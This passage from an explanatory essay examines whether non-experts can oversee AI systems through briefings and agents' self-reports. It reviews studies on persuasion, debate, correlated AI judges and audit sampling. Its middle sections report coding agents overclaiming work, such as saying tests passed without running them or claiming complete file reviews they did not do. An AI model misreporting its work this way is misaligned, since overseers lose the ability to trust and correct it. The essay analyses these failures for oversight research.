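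About half of the readers had to guess which kind of abstract they were reading. They were right 35 times out of 98, or 36 per cent, when random guessing would have given 33 per cent. They recognised only three of the 33 abstracts the model had written by itself, and thought 20 were purely human work. One reader attributed an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher". These readers were moderately confident in their guesses.

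The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even when it came out in 2024, so today's models are unlikely to be easier to spot. Disclosing that an abstract was fully AI-written made almost no difference to readers' trust. On a scale from −2 to 2, readers who knew gave such abstracts an average of 0.54, and those who had to guess gave them 0.51. Knowing that a person had written an abstract appeared to raise trust more, with an average of 0.78 among readers who knew and 0.38 among those who had to guess.

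These readers were the most expert in any of the experiments on AI summaries described here, and they were reading about their own field. But they were judging who wrote an abstract and how good it was, not making a decision based on it, and the study doesn't show whether expertise would have protected them from a slanted summary.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The strongest evidence against alarm comes from a much longer experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In the first, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

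Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that most experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

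Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument in the LessWrong post *Where is all the AI persuasion?* He writes that AI systems now beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in studies, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. The explanation may be mostly about attention, since people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot and can stop if they find a political conversation tiresome.

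A board member can't do that with her papers. She receives the briefing because there is a vote, and it covers exactly the subject of that vote, so whoever configured it doesn't have to wait for the ordering agent to come up in conversation. The main reason to think covert AI influence is weak in politics therefore doesn't apply to her.

How soon the reader decides also matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. Most of the effect would be gone before an election months away. The board member, however, reads her briefing the night before she votes, so its influence only has to last about twelve hours to affect her vote, and the agent will already be ordering medicines if she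 changes her mind in the spring.

She also has no settled view to defend. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against opinions people already held, whereas she had probably never thought about whether software should stop when a pharmacist cancels an order. The familiarity results from the search experiment also suggest that she would be easier to sway, at least with favourable summaries.

Other differences should make a briefing less persuasive than the open conversation. For example, a two-page briefing can't answer each doubt as it arises, as a chatbot can. How persuasive such conversations are also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The same ranking may not hold for summaries, since a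 model that argues well might also summarise fairly when asked to.

Xu and colleagues' search summaries are a more sensible basis for forecasting a briefing's effect than the figures of 1 and 21 points, because people read a short text, weren't told it was meant to persuade them, and answered straight afterwards. The summaries moved attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations, much closer to the open conversation's 0.36 than to the covert chatbot's 0.034. On regulation, favourable summaries moved people by 0.04 and unfavourable ones by 0.23. The subjects and questions differed between the studies, so this is only a rough guide.

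### From shoppers to overseers

Participants in these experiments chose garbage bags for a hypothetical friend or gave their opinions on raw milk, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. None of the experiments tested ministers, judges, managers or board members making decisions within their own authority.

Real overseers might read more carefully than the experiments' participants, because they may have to defend their decisions. They can also ask questions, and a colleague may know something the briefing left out. On a familiar political issue, a legislator's party and voters would probably outweigh any summary. The experiments are a better guide to technical decisions on which overseers have no position and which they have no time to study. Overseers also depend most on briefings for these decisions.

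There is no strong reason to think that authority itself makes people immune to a summary's slant. Zelizer, Dorssom and Kirkland found that legislators learned from research about as well as members of the public did. As with other readers, a summary probably pulls overseers towards its slant, more so when it comes first, and they probably don't fully notice. The size of the effect may be different for overseers.

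The number of votes a briefing changes depends on how divided the directors already are, as well as on how far it shifts their opinions. Suppose the opinions of 100 directors follow a bell curve, their votes follow their opinions, and half of them would approve a release before reading the briefing. A favourable briefing that shifted everyone's opinion by a quarter of a standard deviation would raise approvals from 50 to about 60. If 90 would have approved anyway, the same briefing would add only about four votes. In that case, an equally strong unfavourable briefing would remove about five.

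A configurer therefore gains little by adding praise to a briefing for a board that usually says yes, but leaving out a warning could matter more. In the shopping experiment, negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones, and in the search experiment, only the summaries of harms clearly changed views on regulation. The board member might have voted differently after reading about the 14 ignored cancellations, but probably wouldn't have after reading another sentence about faster ordering.

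## Can people supervise AI agents by reading the agents' own reports?

The board member's briefing came from a different system than the one she was judging, but once the ordering agent is in use, it may write its own briefings. Suppose it ends each night's work with a message to a hospital's pharmacy manager: "Placed 212 orders and processed all cancellations. No issues." This is a *self-report*, an AI agent's own account of what it did, usually its final message. The pharmacy manager is now the overseer, and she is getting information about the agent's work from the agent itself.

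Employees also report on their own work, and may not mention the parts they skipped. But an AI agent also leaves a log of its actions that it doesn't write itself, so researchers can compare what it reported with what it did. They have done this mostly with coding agents, which write and change software for developers, because large collections of their logs are public. The people who read these agents' reports usually know how to program, so they are better able to spot a problem than the pharmacy manager.

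### Summaries of summaries

The idea of judging long AI work through shorter accounts of it predates today's agents. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels in stages. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one short text remained. Someone who had never read the novel could judge any step by comparing a summary with the few pages it summarised. OpenAI intended this as a test of scalable oversight.

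A final summary can lose many important facts even when every step looks acceptable. Suppose each layer of summary keeps an important fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Two layers then keep it 64 per cent of the time, and three layers 51 per cent. A reviewer who checked only one step would find 80 per cent of the important facts kept, and wouldn't know that the final summary had lost nearly half. To keep 80 per cent over three layers, each layer would have to keep about 93 per cent.

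Real layers probably aren't independent. If the same model writes all three, a fact that survives the first layer is more likely to survive the others, so the total loss would be smaller. But the model would also tend to drop the same kinds of facts every time. If it treats an ignored cancellation as a minor detail, ignored cancellations will rarely reach the top.

Modern agents produce layers like these when they divide up a job. The main agent gives parts of the work to subagents, then writes its self-report partly from what they report back. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Claude Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

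### One action in eleven

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures how much of an agent's work its self-report covers. It uses 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and the coding agents working on their projects. The agents took 355,942 actions in all, such as reading a file or running a command. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical self-report made four claims.

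They measured omission as the share of actions that no claim in the self-report referred to, which averaged 90.6 per cent. To measure what they call recoverability, they gave a language model only the self-report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored each list against the action log from 0 to 1, deducting for wrong guesses and missing actions. The average was 0.20, which they interpret as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log.

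These figures mostly reflect how short the reports were, so they are not as bad as they sound. Each claim could match only one action, so a report with four claims could refer to at most four of 59 actions, or 7 per cent. In the recoverability test, a model that correctly listed four actions and then stopped would have scored 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

A self-report can reasonably leave actions out, since one that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The pharmacy manager wants to know about the actions that would make her step in, not each time the agent opened a stock list. The omission measure counts every action equally, so it can't show whether the actions she wants to know about are missing.

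Short or patchy reports are barely a warning sign that an agent's work will need correcting. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write in their summary that omission didn't depend on whether a person later had to correct the work. Their detailed analysis, however, shows that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code. That difference is too small to help anyone decide which reports to distrust.

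Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims. A language model compared claims with the log and found no support for 35.3 per cent of them. But when the researchers checked 99 of the model's judgments by hand, they agreed with only 56 per cent. The model had accepted 67 per cent of these claims, and the human reader accepted 36 per cent. So they report the 35.3 per cent figure but draw no conclusion from it. The failed check is still useful, because an institution might easily have given a language model the same job and trusted the answer.

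Some of the claims checked by hand were plainly unsupported. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running a test. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to add code to a project), but its log showed only that it had looked at existing material.

The researchers also compared the self-reports with the plans that many agents state before they start. On average, agents abandoned about 28 per cent of their planned steps. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. The comparison was crude, since it sorted everything into six types of action and most reports contained only a few claims. It also doesn't show why the reports resemble the plans in these cases. But it suggests that a self-report is least reliable when the agent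 has done something unexpected.

### Claiming to have read every file

An *overclaim* is an agent's report of work that its action log shows it did not do. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often agents overclaim when nobody pressures them to. They gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Every model could process all the files, and the researchers asked each one to explain how it had scoped its review.

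The test credited an agent with reading a whole file if a single line found only in that file appeared in the agent's search results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading, meaning that the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

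The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which makes it possible to see what a reader would have missed.

| What the agent did and reported | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

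Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The misses came from unseen evidence, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83 per cent of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 2 per cent of the time when they hadn't.

The agents that admitted to gaps missed the most defects, but their reports were more useful because a reader would know that someone still had to check the remaining files. A company that chose agents only by how many defects they found might therefore reject the ones whose reports it could trust.

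An agent's claim of completeness was weak evidence in this test. Agents made 775 such claims, but only 366 agents had touched all the files, so at most 47 per cent of the claims could have been true.

The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, with misleading reports in 59 per cent of its incomplete runs, and all of those reports contained false claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna had the highest rate, at 96 per cent. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it failed to mention the gap in about two-thirds of its incomplete runs. A fact-checker looking only for false statements would have approved nearly all of Grok's reports.

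In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to delegate to subagents or forbade them to. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to touch every file, but their reporting did not improve. When their reviews were incomplete, 83 to 100 per cent of their reports were misleading, depending on the model. In the Claude models, delegation made incomplete reviews more likely to result in misleading reports.

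These results could occur without the agents intending to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish their work. If the people or models grading an agent see only its final message, a confident claim of completion may score better than an honest account of what remains. They didn't test this explanation, but OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by o3, an earlier model. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

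These rates are too high to apply to agents' work in general. The researchers used only five jobs and designed them to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

### Finished work in the wrong place

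*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) gives a better idea of how common the problem is in ordinary work. The researchers also used SWE-chat, sampling 435 work reports and comparing each claim with the earlier conversation and log. In 162 of the reports, or 37 per cent, they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support, and 57 reports had three or more.

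This rate is lower than in OverclaimBench, where 55 per cent of all runs ended in a misleading report. Yang and colleagues found the lower rate even though they counted more kinds of error, including wrong numbers and mistaken technical explanations as well as false claims about finished work. The everyday rate is still high enough that the pharmacy manager couldn't treat a bad report as a rare accident.

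To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, researchers examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of these, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. The next largest group, 13 per cent, misdescribed something the agent had observed. In one case, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

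Many of the overstated claims accompanied real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to a shared server and reported "Done." But it had sent the changes to the wrong place, so the person who asked for them still didn't have them. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the new version hadn't started and the healthy service was the old one.

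Checking whether an action appears in the log wouldn't catch errors like these, because the tests and the delivery really happened. The checker would also have to know what the task required. The ordering agent could make the same mistake if it messaged the supplier and reported a cancellation as processed without finding out whether the supplier had stopped the order. The checker would find the message in the log even if the medicine was still going to arrive.

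Correcting such a problem took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. In these exchanges, 40 per cent of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18 per cent in other sessions. This part of the study could not include false claims that no user questioned, so the most damaging errors may be missing from it.

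### What developers check instead

An unreliable self-report would matter less if people routinely compared it with the log. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on 17 developers' descriptions of how they oversee their agents. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and most used agents every day. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. A few read every line of its code afterwards, at least for important projects, but many relied on shortcuts.

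One shortcut was to read the agent's plan and assume the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one developer said. This works well as long as the agent keeps to the plan. But if the agent departs from the plan and its self-report then drifts back towards it, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, the report will match the plan but not the work. A careful reader could take that match as confirmation that the agent followed the plan.

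Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. Several trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language he had started using a month earlier, and said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can examine everything a fast agent produces. Their view is reasonable, but people who defer to an agent on unfamiliar subjects check its work least where they are least able to notice a mistake. The pharmacy manager would have this problem with every technical report.

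The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents handled smaller tasks. Agents can now work for much longer without supervision, which makes reading everything they do even less practical.

### Green ticks

A better display might help people check an agent's work without reading the whole log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design one for an agent that used a web browser to answer questions. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

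In the first study, participants used an existing display that listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the participants noticed.

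The second study compared three ways of condensing the log. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because each display came with different questions. But participants' explanations support it, since people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

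For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with links to the relevant parts of the log. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1 per cent) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9 per cent) with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. With the new display, they found errors about 40 seconds faster. Their average confidence also rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, though with so few people this estimate is also very uncertain.

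The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the ticks beside the requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. A well-organised page can therefore make a self-report more convincing without adding independent evidence. The researchers suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence, but they didn't test the display without them.

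### Forty-three missed defects

People can also check an agent's work actively and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with some knowledge of the programming language Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned everyone that these tests covered only basic functions.

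Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43 (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they had not.

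Participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 misses, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. Often the checks were too general, such as running the example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

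Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. Participants did better in the second half of the study, after they had seen their results from the first, but their confidence hardly changed.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one that had visibly failed, and one of 11 when a task without any defect came in between. Only six people did the tasks in that order, so this is a hint at most. If the pattern is real, people overseeing an agent that usually works well will tend to become less careful between failures.

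Dissanayake and colleagues used short tasks and defects that varied widely in difficulty, so the rate of 43 in 71 wouldn't apply elsewhere. The pharmacy manager's position is harder in one respect, because the participants could run the code and see what happened, whereas she has only a message and perhaps a log she can't interpret.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested what happens when overseers have time to investigate a claim themselves. They used questions that most people can't answer unaided, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with an answer and explanation from GPT-4 for each question, and told them that the answers were correct most of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without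 using AI.

GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. After their research, participants were right about 74 per cent of the time, so on average they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them had research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer, but these didn't improve their accuracy.

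Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who found support for one step of an explanation may have become surer of the conclusion, even if the mistake was in another step. Another possible cause is misleading online material about these questions, which could have misled people whether or not they had seen GPT-4's answer first. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer were right 73 per cent of the time, but that group is too small to distinguish between the two causes.

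Participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an even older model, before deciding whether it was right. Their accuracy was 71 per cent, slightly below the model's own 75 per cent. Those who caught its mistakes often did so by getting it to contradict itself.

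Both models are very old. A current model would make fewer mistakes on questions like these and would probably contradict itself less, so looking for contradictions may no longer catch errors as well. The experiments also tested answers to questions, not reports on an agent's actions. But the pharmacy manager could make a similar mistake. If she checks three of the 212 orders and finds no problems, she may feel surer that the agent processed every cancellation, even though none of the three involved one.

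### Instructions that change the self-report

A configurer can influence an agent's self-report as they can any other briefing, even though the report may seem to come from the agent alone. Suppose the ordering agent can't open the file that lists one ward's cancellations. If the configurer used the system prompt to tell the agent to list anything that blocked its work, the pharmacy manager is more likely to hear about the file. If the configurer asked only for a short message, the agent may leave the problem out, and she wouldn't notice unless she already knew about the file.

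Asking for a candid account isn't always enough. OverclaimBench asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, and most agents with incomplete reviews still misled the reader. Instructions can also affect how much work agents do in the first place. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's complaint that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, told Opus 5 not to use subagents unless the user asked, overriding users' own settings. If the complaint is accurate, the instruction may have led Opus 5 to read fewer files, since the models in the delegation experiment generally read more when they used subagents.

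Whoever configures an AI system that checks self-reports has similar influence. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the relevant logs and had it look for unfaithful claims in a set of reports. When they only asked whether it could find any, it caught 60 per cent of them. When they gave it detailed instructions based on the types of error they had found, it caught 87 per cent in the same reports, and a larger share of its alarms were correct. The difference is large, though it may be inflated because the same team wrote the instructions and approved the labels that defined a correct answer.

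The pharmacy manager sees only the message "No issues." If someone at the vendor deletes the agent's instruction to list obstacles, her morning reports may become shorter and more reassuring, and she could reasonably conclude that the agent has improved.

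## Which safeguards help a non-expert check a briefing?

The pharmacy manager and the board member don't have time to become experts, but they can change how briefings reach them. They could hear from an opponent, have someone audit a sample, or stop the product manager from writing the prompt. These measures differ greatly in cost, and most catch one kind of failure but miss another.

### Two advocates and a judge

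Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between interested parties can sometimes make up for a reader's lack of sophistication. If the product manager leaves out the ignored cancellations, a rival who wants to stop the release has a reason to mention them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed an AI version called *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge, human or AI, picks one. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can often question it. In most of these experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so it resembles a briefing system with slanted instructions.

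*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging early result. People answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't see. The models could quote from the stories, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. The human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. When the researchers made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy.

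The board member is in a similar position, because her informants have access to a record she hasn't read. An opponent helps partly by showing her passages that a lone adviser would leave out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier study with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, and when there was an article to read, giving it to the judge worked better than a debate about it. When consultants could choose which answer to defend,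 judges believed wrong consultants as readily as correct ones.

Those experiments used models that are now old. Two newer studies tested people who already had beliefs about the topic. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancies. In 140 of the consultancies, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end in only 49 per cent of these.

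In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 judges. They started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of their gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start. An accuracy of 57.6 per cent would also be a poor basis for approving a hospital system.

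Judges did better in groups. When several judges read the same debate and voted separately, with confident votes counting for more, the groups' answers rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent correct. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as people in the discussion groups were right 63 per cent of the time before they talked and 62 per cent afterwards. A board could copy the separate voting by having each director read two opposing briefings and record a vote before the meeting.

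A single critique may give a non-expert most of the benefit of a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI model judged the answer. In three of five pairings of models, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with the proposer alone. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Letting the critic agree also avoids a weakness of forced debate, where somebody has to invent objections to a sound system.

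In the other two pairings the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. A retired finance director would easily avoid the first problem, since almost any good model can find faults in a software record better than she can. The second is harder to avoid, because if the critic claims that the agent ignored 14 cancellations, she has to check this instead of treating it as one more opinion. The critic should therefore give the page number.

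A one-page critique added to a two-page briefing takes the board member a few more minutes to read, and it won't always make her more accurate. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned an older model. They did better than the others when that model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not clearly higher, and their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

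### Why two copies are not two opinions

Carro and colleagues used copies of one model on both sides, as debate experiments often do. The copies get opposite instructions but have the same training. A copy told to find reasons to delay the release may well report a finding that the other copy left out. But neither copy will report a finding that the model doesn't recognise as serious, or one on page 1,912 if the search software never passed that page to the model.

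Checking a briefing with models from different companies is a limited safeguard, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

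Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better, and the correlation between them was 0.56. Three judges count as three when they are uncorrelated and as one when they are perfectly correlated. At 0.56, they count as about 1.4, which is 3 divided by (1 + 2 × 0.56), so an aide who consulted all three would have gained less than half of a second opinion. The three models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

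Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one question. These studies tested multiple-choice answers and verdicts, so the exact figures may not apply to omissions from briefings.

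Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the amount of independent evidence. But the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was slightly more accurate on the same questions, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5 for the mixed panel, so adding variety through weaker judges can reduce accuracy.

The board would probably get more independence from a person with a different interest than from a third model. The outside tester, or a pharmacist from one of the hospitals, could write the instructions for the opposing briefing and decide which folders its model opens. If the product manager configured both sides, he could make the case against the release weak, and the board would still be more confident than if it had read only one briefing.

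### Links that few readers follow

Many AI systems now link their claims to sources. These links make factual errors easy to find, but only if someone clicks them. For example, a reader who doubts that the agent ignored "4 cancellations" can click and see that the record has 14.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked and received answers with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 per cent, although checking just meant hovering over a number to see the web address. Citations made people trust the answers more, even when they were random.

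A link that nobody follows can do harm, because it makes a briefing more convincing without making it more accurate. People who did check the links trusted the answers less, but that may be because doubtful readers are more likely to check.

Other studies have found similarly little checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students were asked to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, yet they hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults' Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of searches that displayed an AI summary and 15 per cent of those that didn't, and they hardly ever clicked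 on a source inside the summary. But people searching at home may already have had their answer, and a director about to vote has more reason to check.

More effort doesn't guarantee better checking. In the large experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who received references spent longer on their first answer and clicked more, but the researchers found no evidence that they noticed when references were invalid.

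Professionals who use AI at work check more, but not everything. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70 per cent of AI-drafted text on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less. Designing software to make checking easier might help. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* describes software that lets a clinician click on any sentence of a summary and see its source in the patient's record. Clinicians found it intuitive and compatible with a busy schedule, but it would take another experiment to show that they catch more mistakes with it.

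Following every link won't reveal an omission, because omitted material has no link. The software could list the pages that no sentence cites, but a two-page briefing with 20 links would leave about 2,980 pages on the list. The software would have to pick out the alarming ones, and whoever wrote the rule for "alarming" would be another configurer.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (November 2026) tests whether a summary leaves out a fact by changing that fact in the source, for example from "14 of 400" to "none of 400", and having a model calculate how probable the same summary is with each version. A summary that mentions the ignored cancellations should become less probable when the source is changed to show none. If the probability barely changes, the summary has probably left the fact out. The method is promising but depends too much on wording. It became considerably worse at detecting omissions when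 the researchers rephrased facts without changing their meaning. Somebody also has to decide which facts to test.

### How many briefings should someone check?

An institution that can't check every briefing can check some at random. If 5 per cent of its briefings hide a material omission, the chance that 20 randomly chosen briefings are all sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Checking 20 therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one bad briefing. Checking 60 raises this to about 95 per cent.

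This assumes that the checker recognises an omission on seeing it, which is doubtful. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions that researchers had planted. The table compares a perfect checker, who has a 5 per cent chance of finding an omission in each check, with one who recognises 30 per cent of omissions and so has a 1.5 per cent chance.

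| Briefings checked | Chance of finding at least one omission: perfect checker | Chance with a checker who recognises 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | 60% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 95% |

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a clinician who received an AI-written discharge summary that listed a patient's medicines but didn't explain why another hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers. The summary read well, and every medicine on the list could have been correct. Only someone who knew that the combination needed a reason would have noticed that the reason was missing. An expert should therefore check a briefing even when its reader is a non-expert.

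Checking a sample of briefings mainly takes experts' time. Comparing 60 briefings with 3,000-page records, at 100 hours each, would take one person about three years. Most records are shorter, and an institution with hundreds of AI briefings a month could manage to check 60 ordinary ones. But a board that receives only six briefings a year can't rely on sampling to keep it safe.

Sampling pages from a single record does little to help a non-expert find one important omission. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen pages out of 3,000 has a 1.7 per cent chance of seeing any particular page. Random checks are better for detecting omissions that a system makes regularly.

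The checker should choose the sample without warning, after the briefings are final, so that a configurer can't take more care over the ones that will be checked. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office also inspects its staff's use of AI without warning. Those inspections don't compare a memo with its record, but her office could do both at once. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, her staff must take AI training and may use AI to improve their work but not to produce final products such as floor speeches. Elsewhere in Congress, enforcement mostly depends on staff reporting a colleague or themselves.

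### One record, forty briefings

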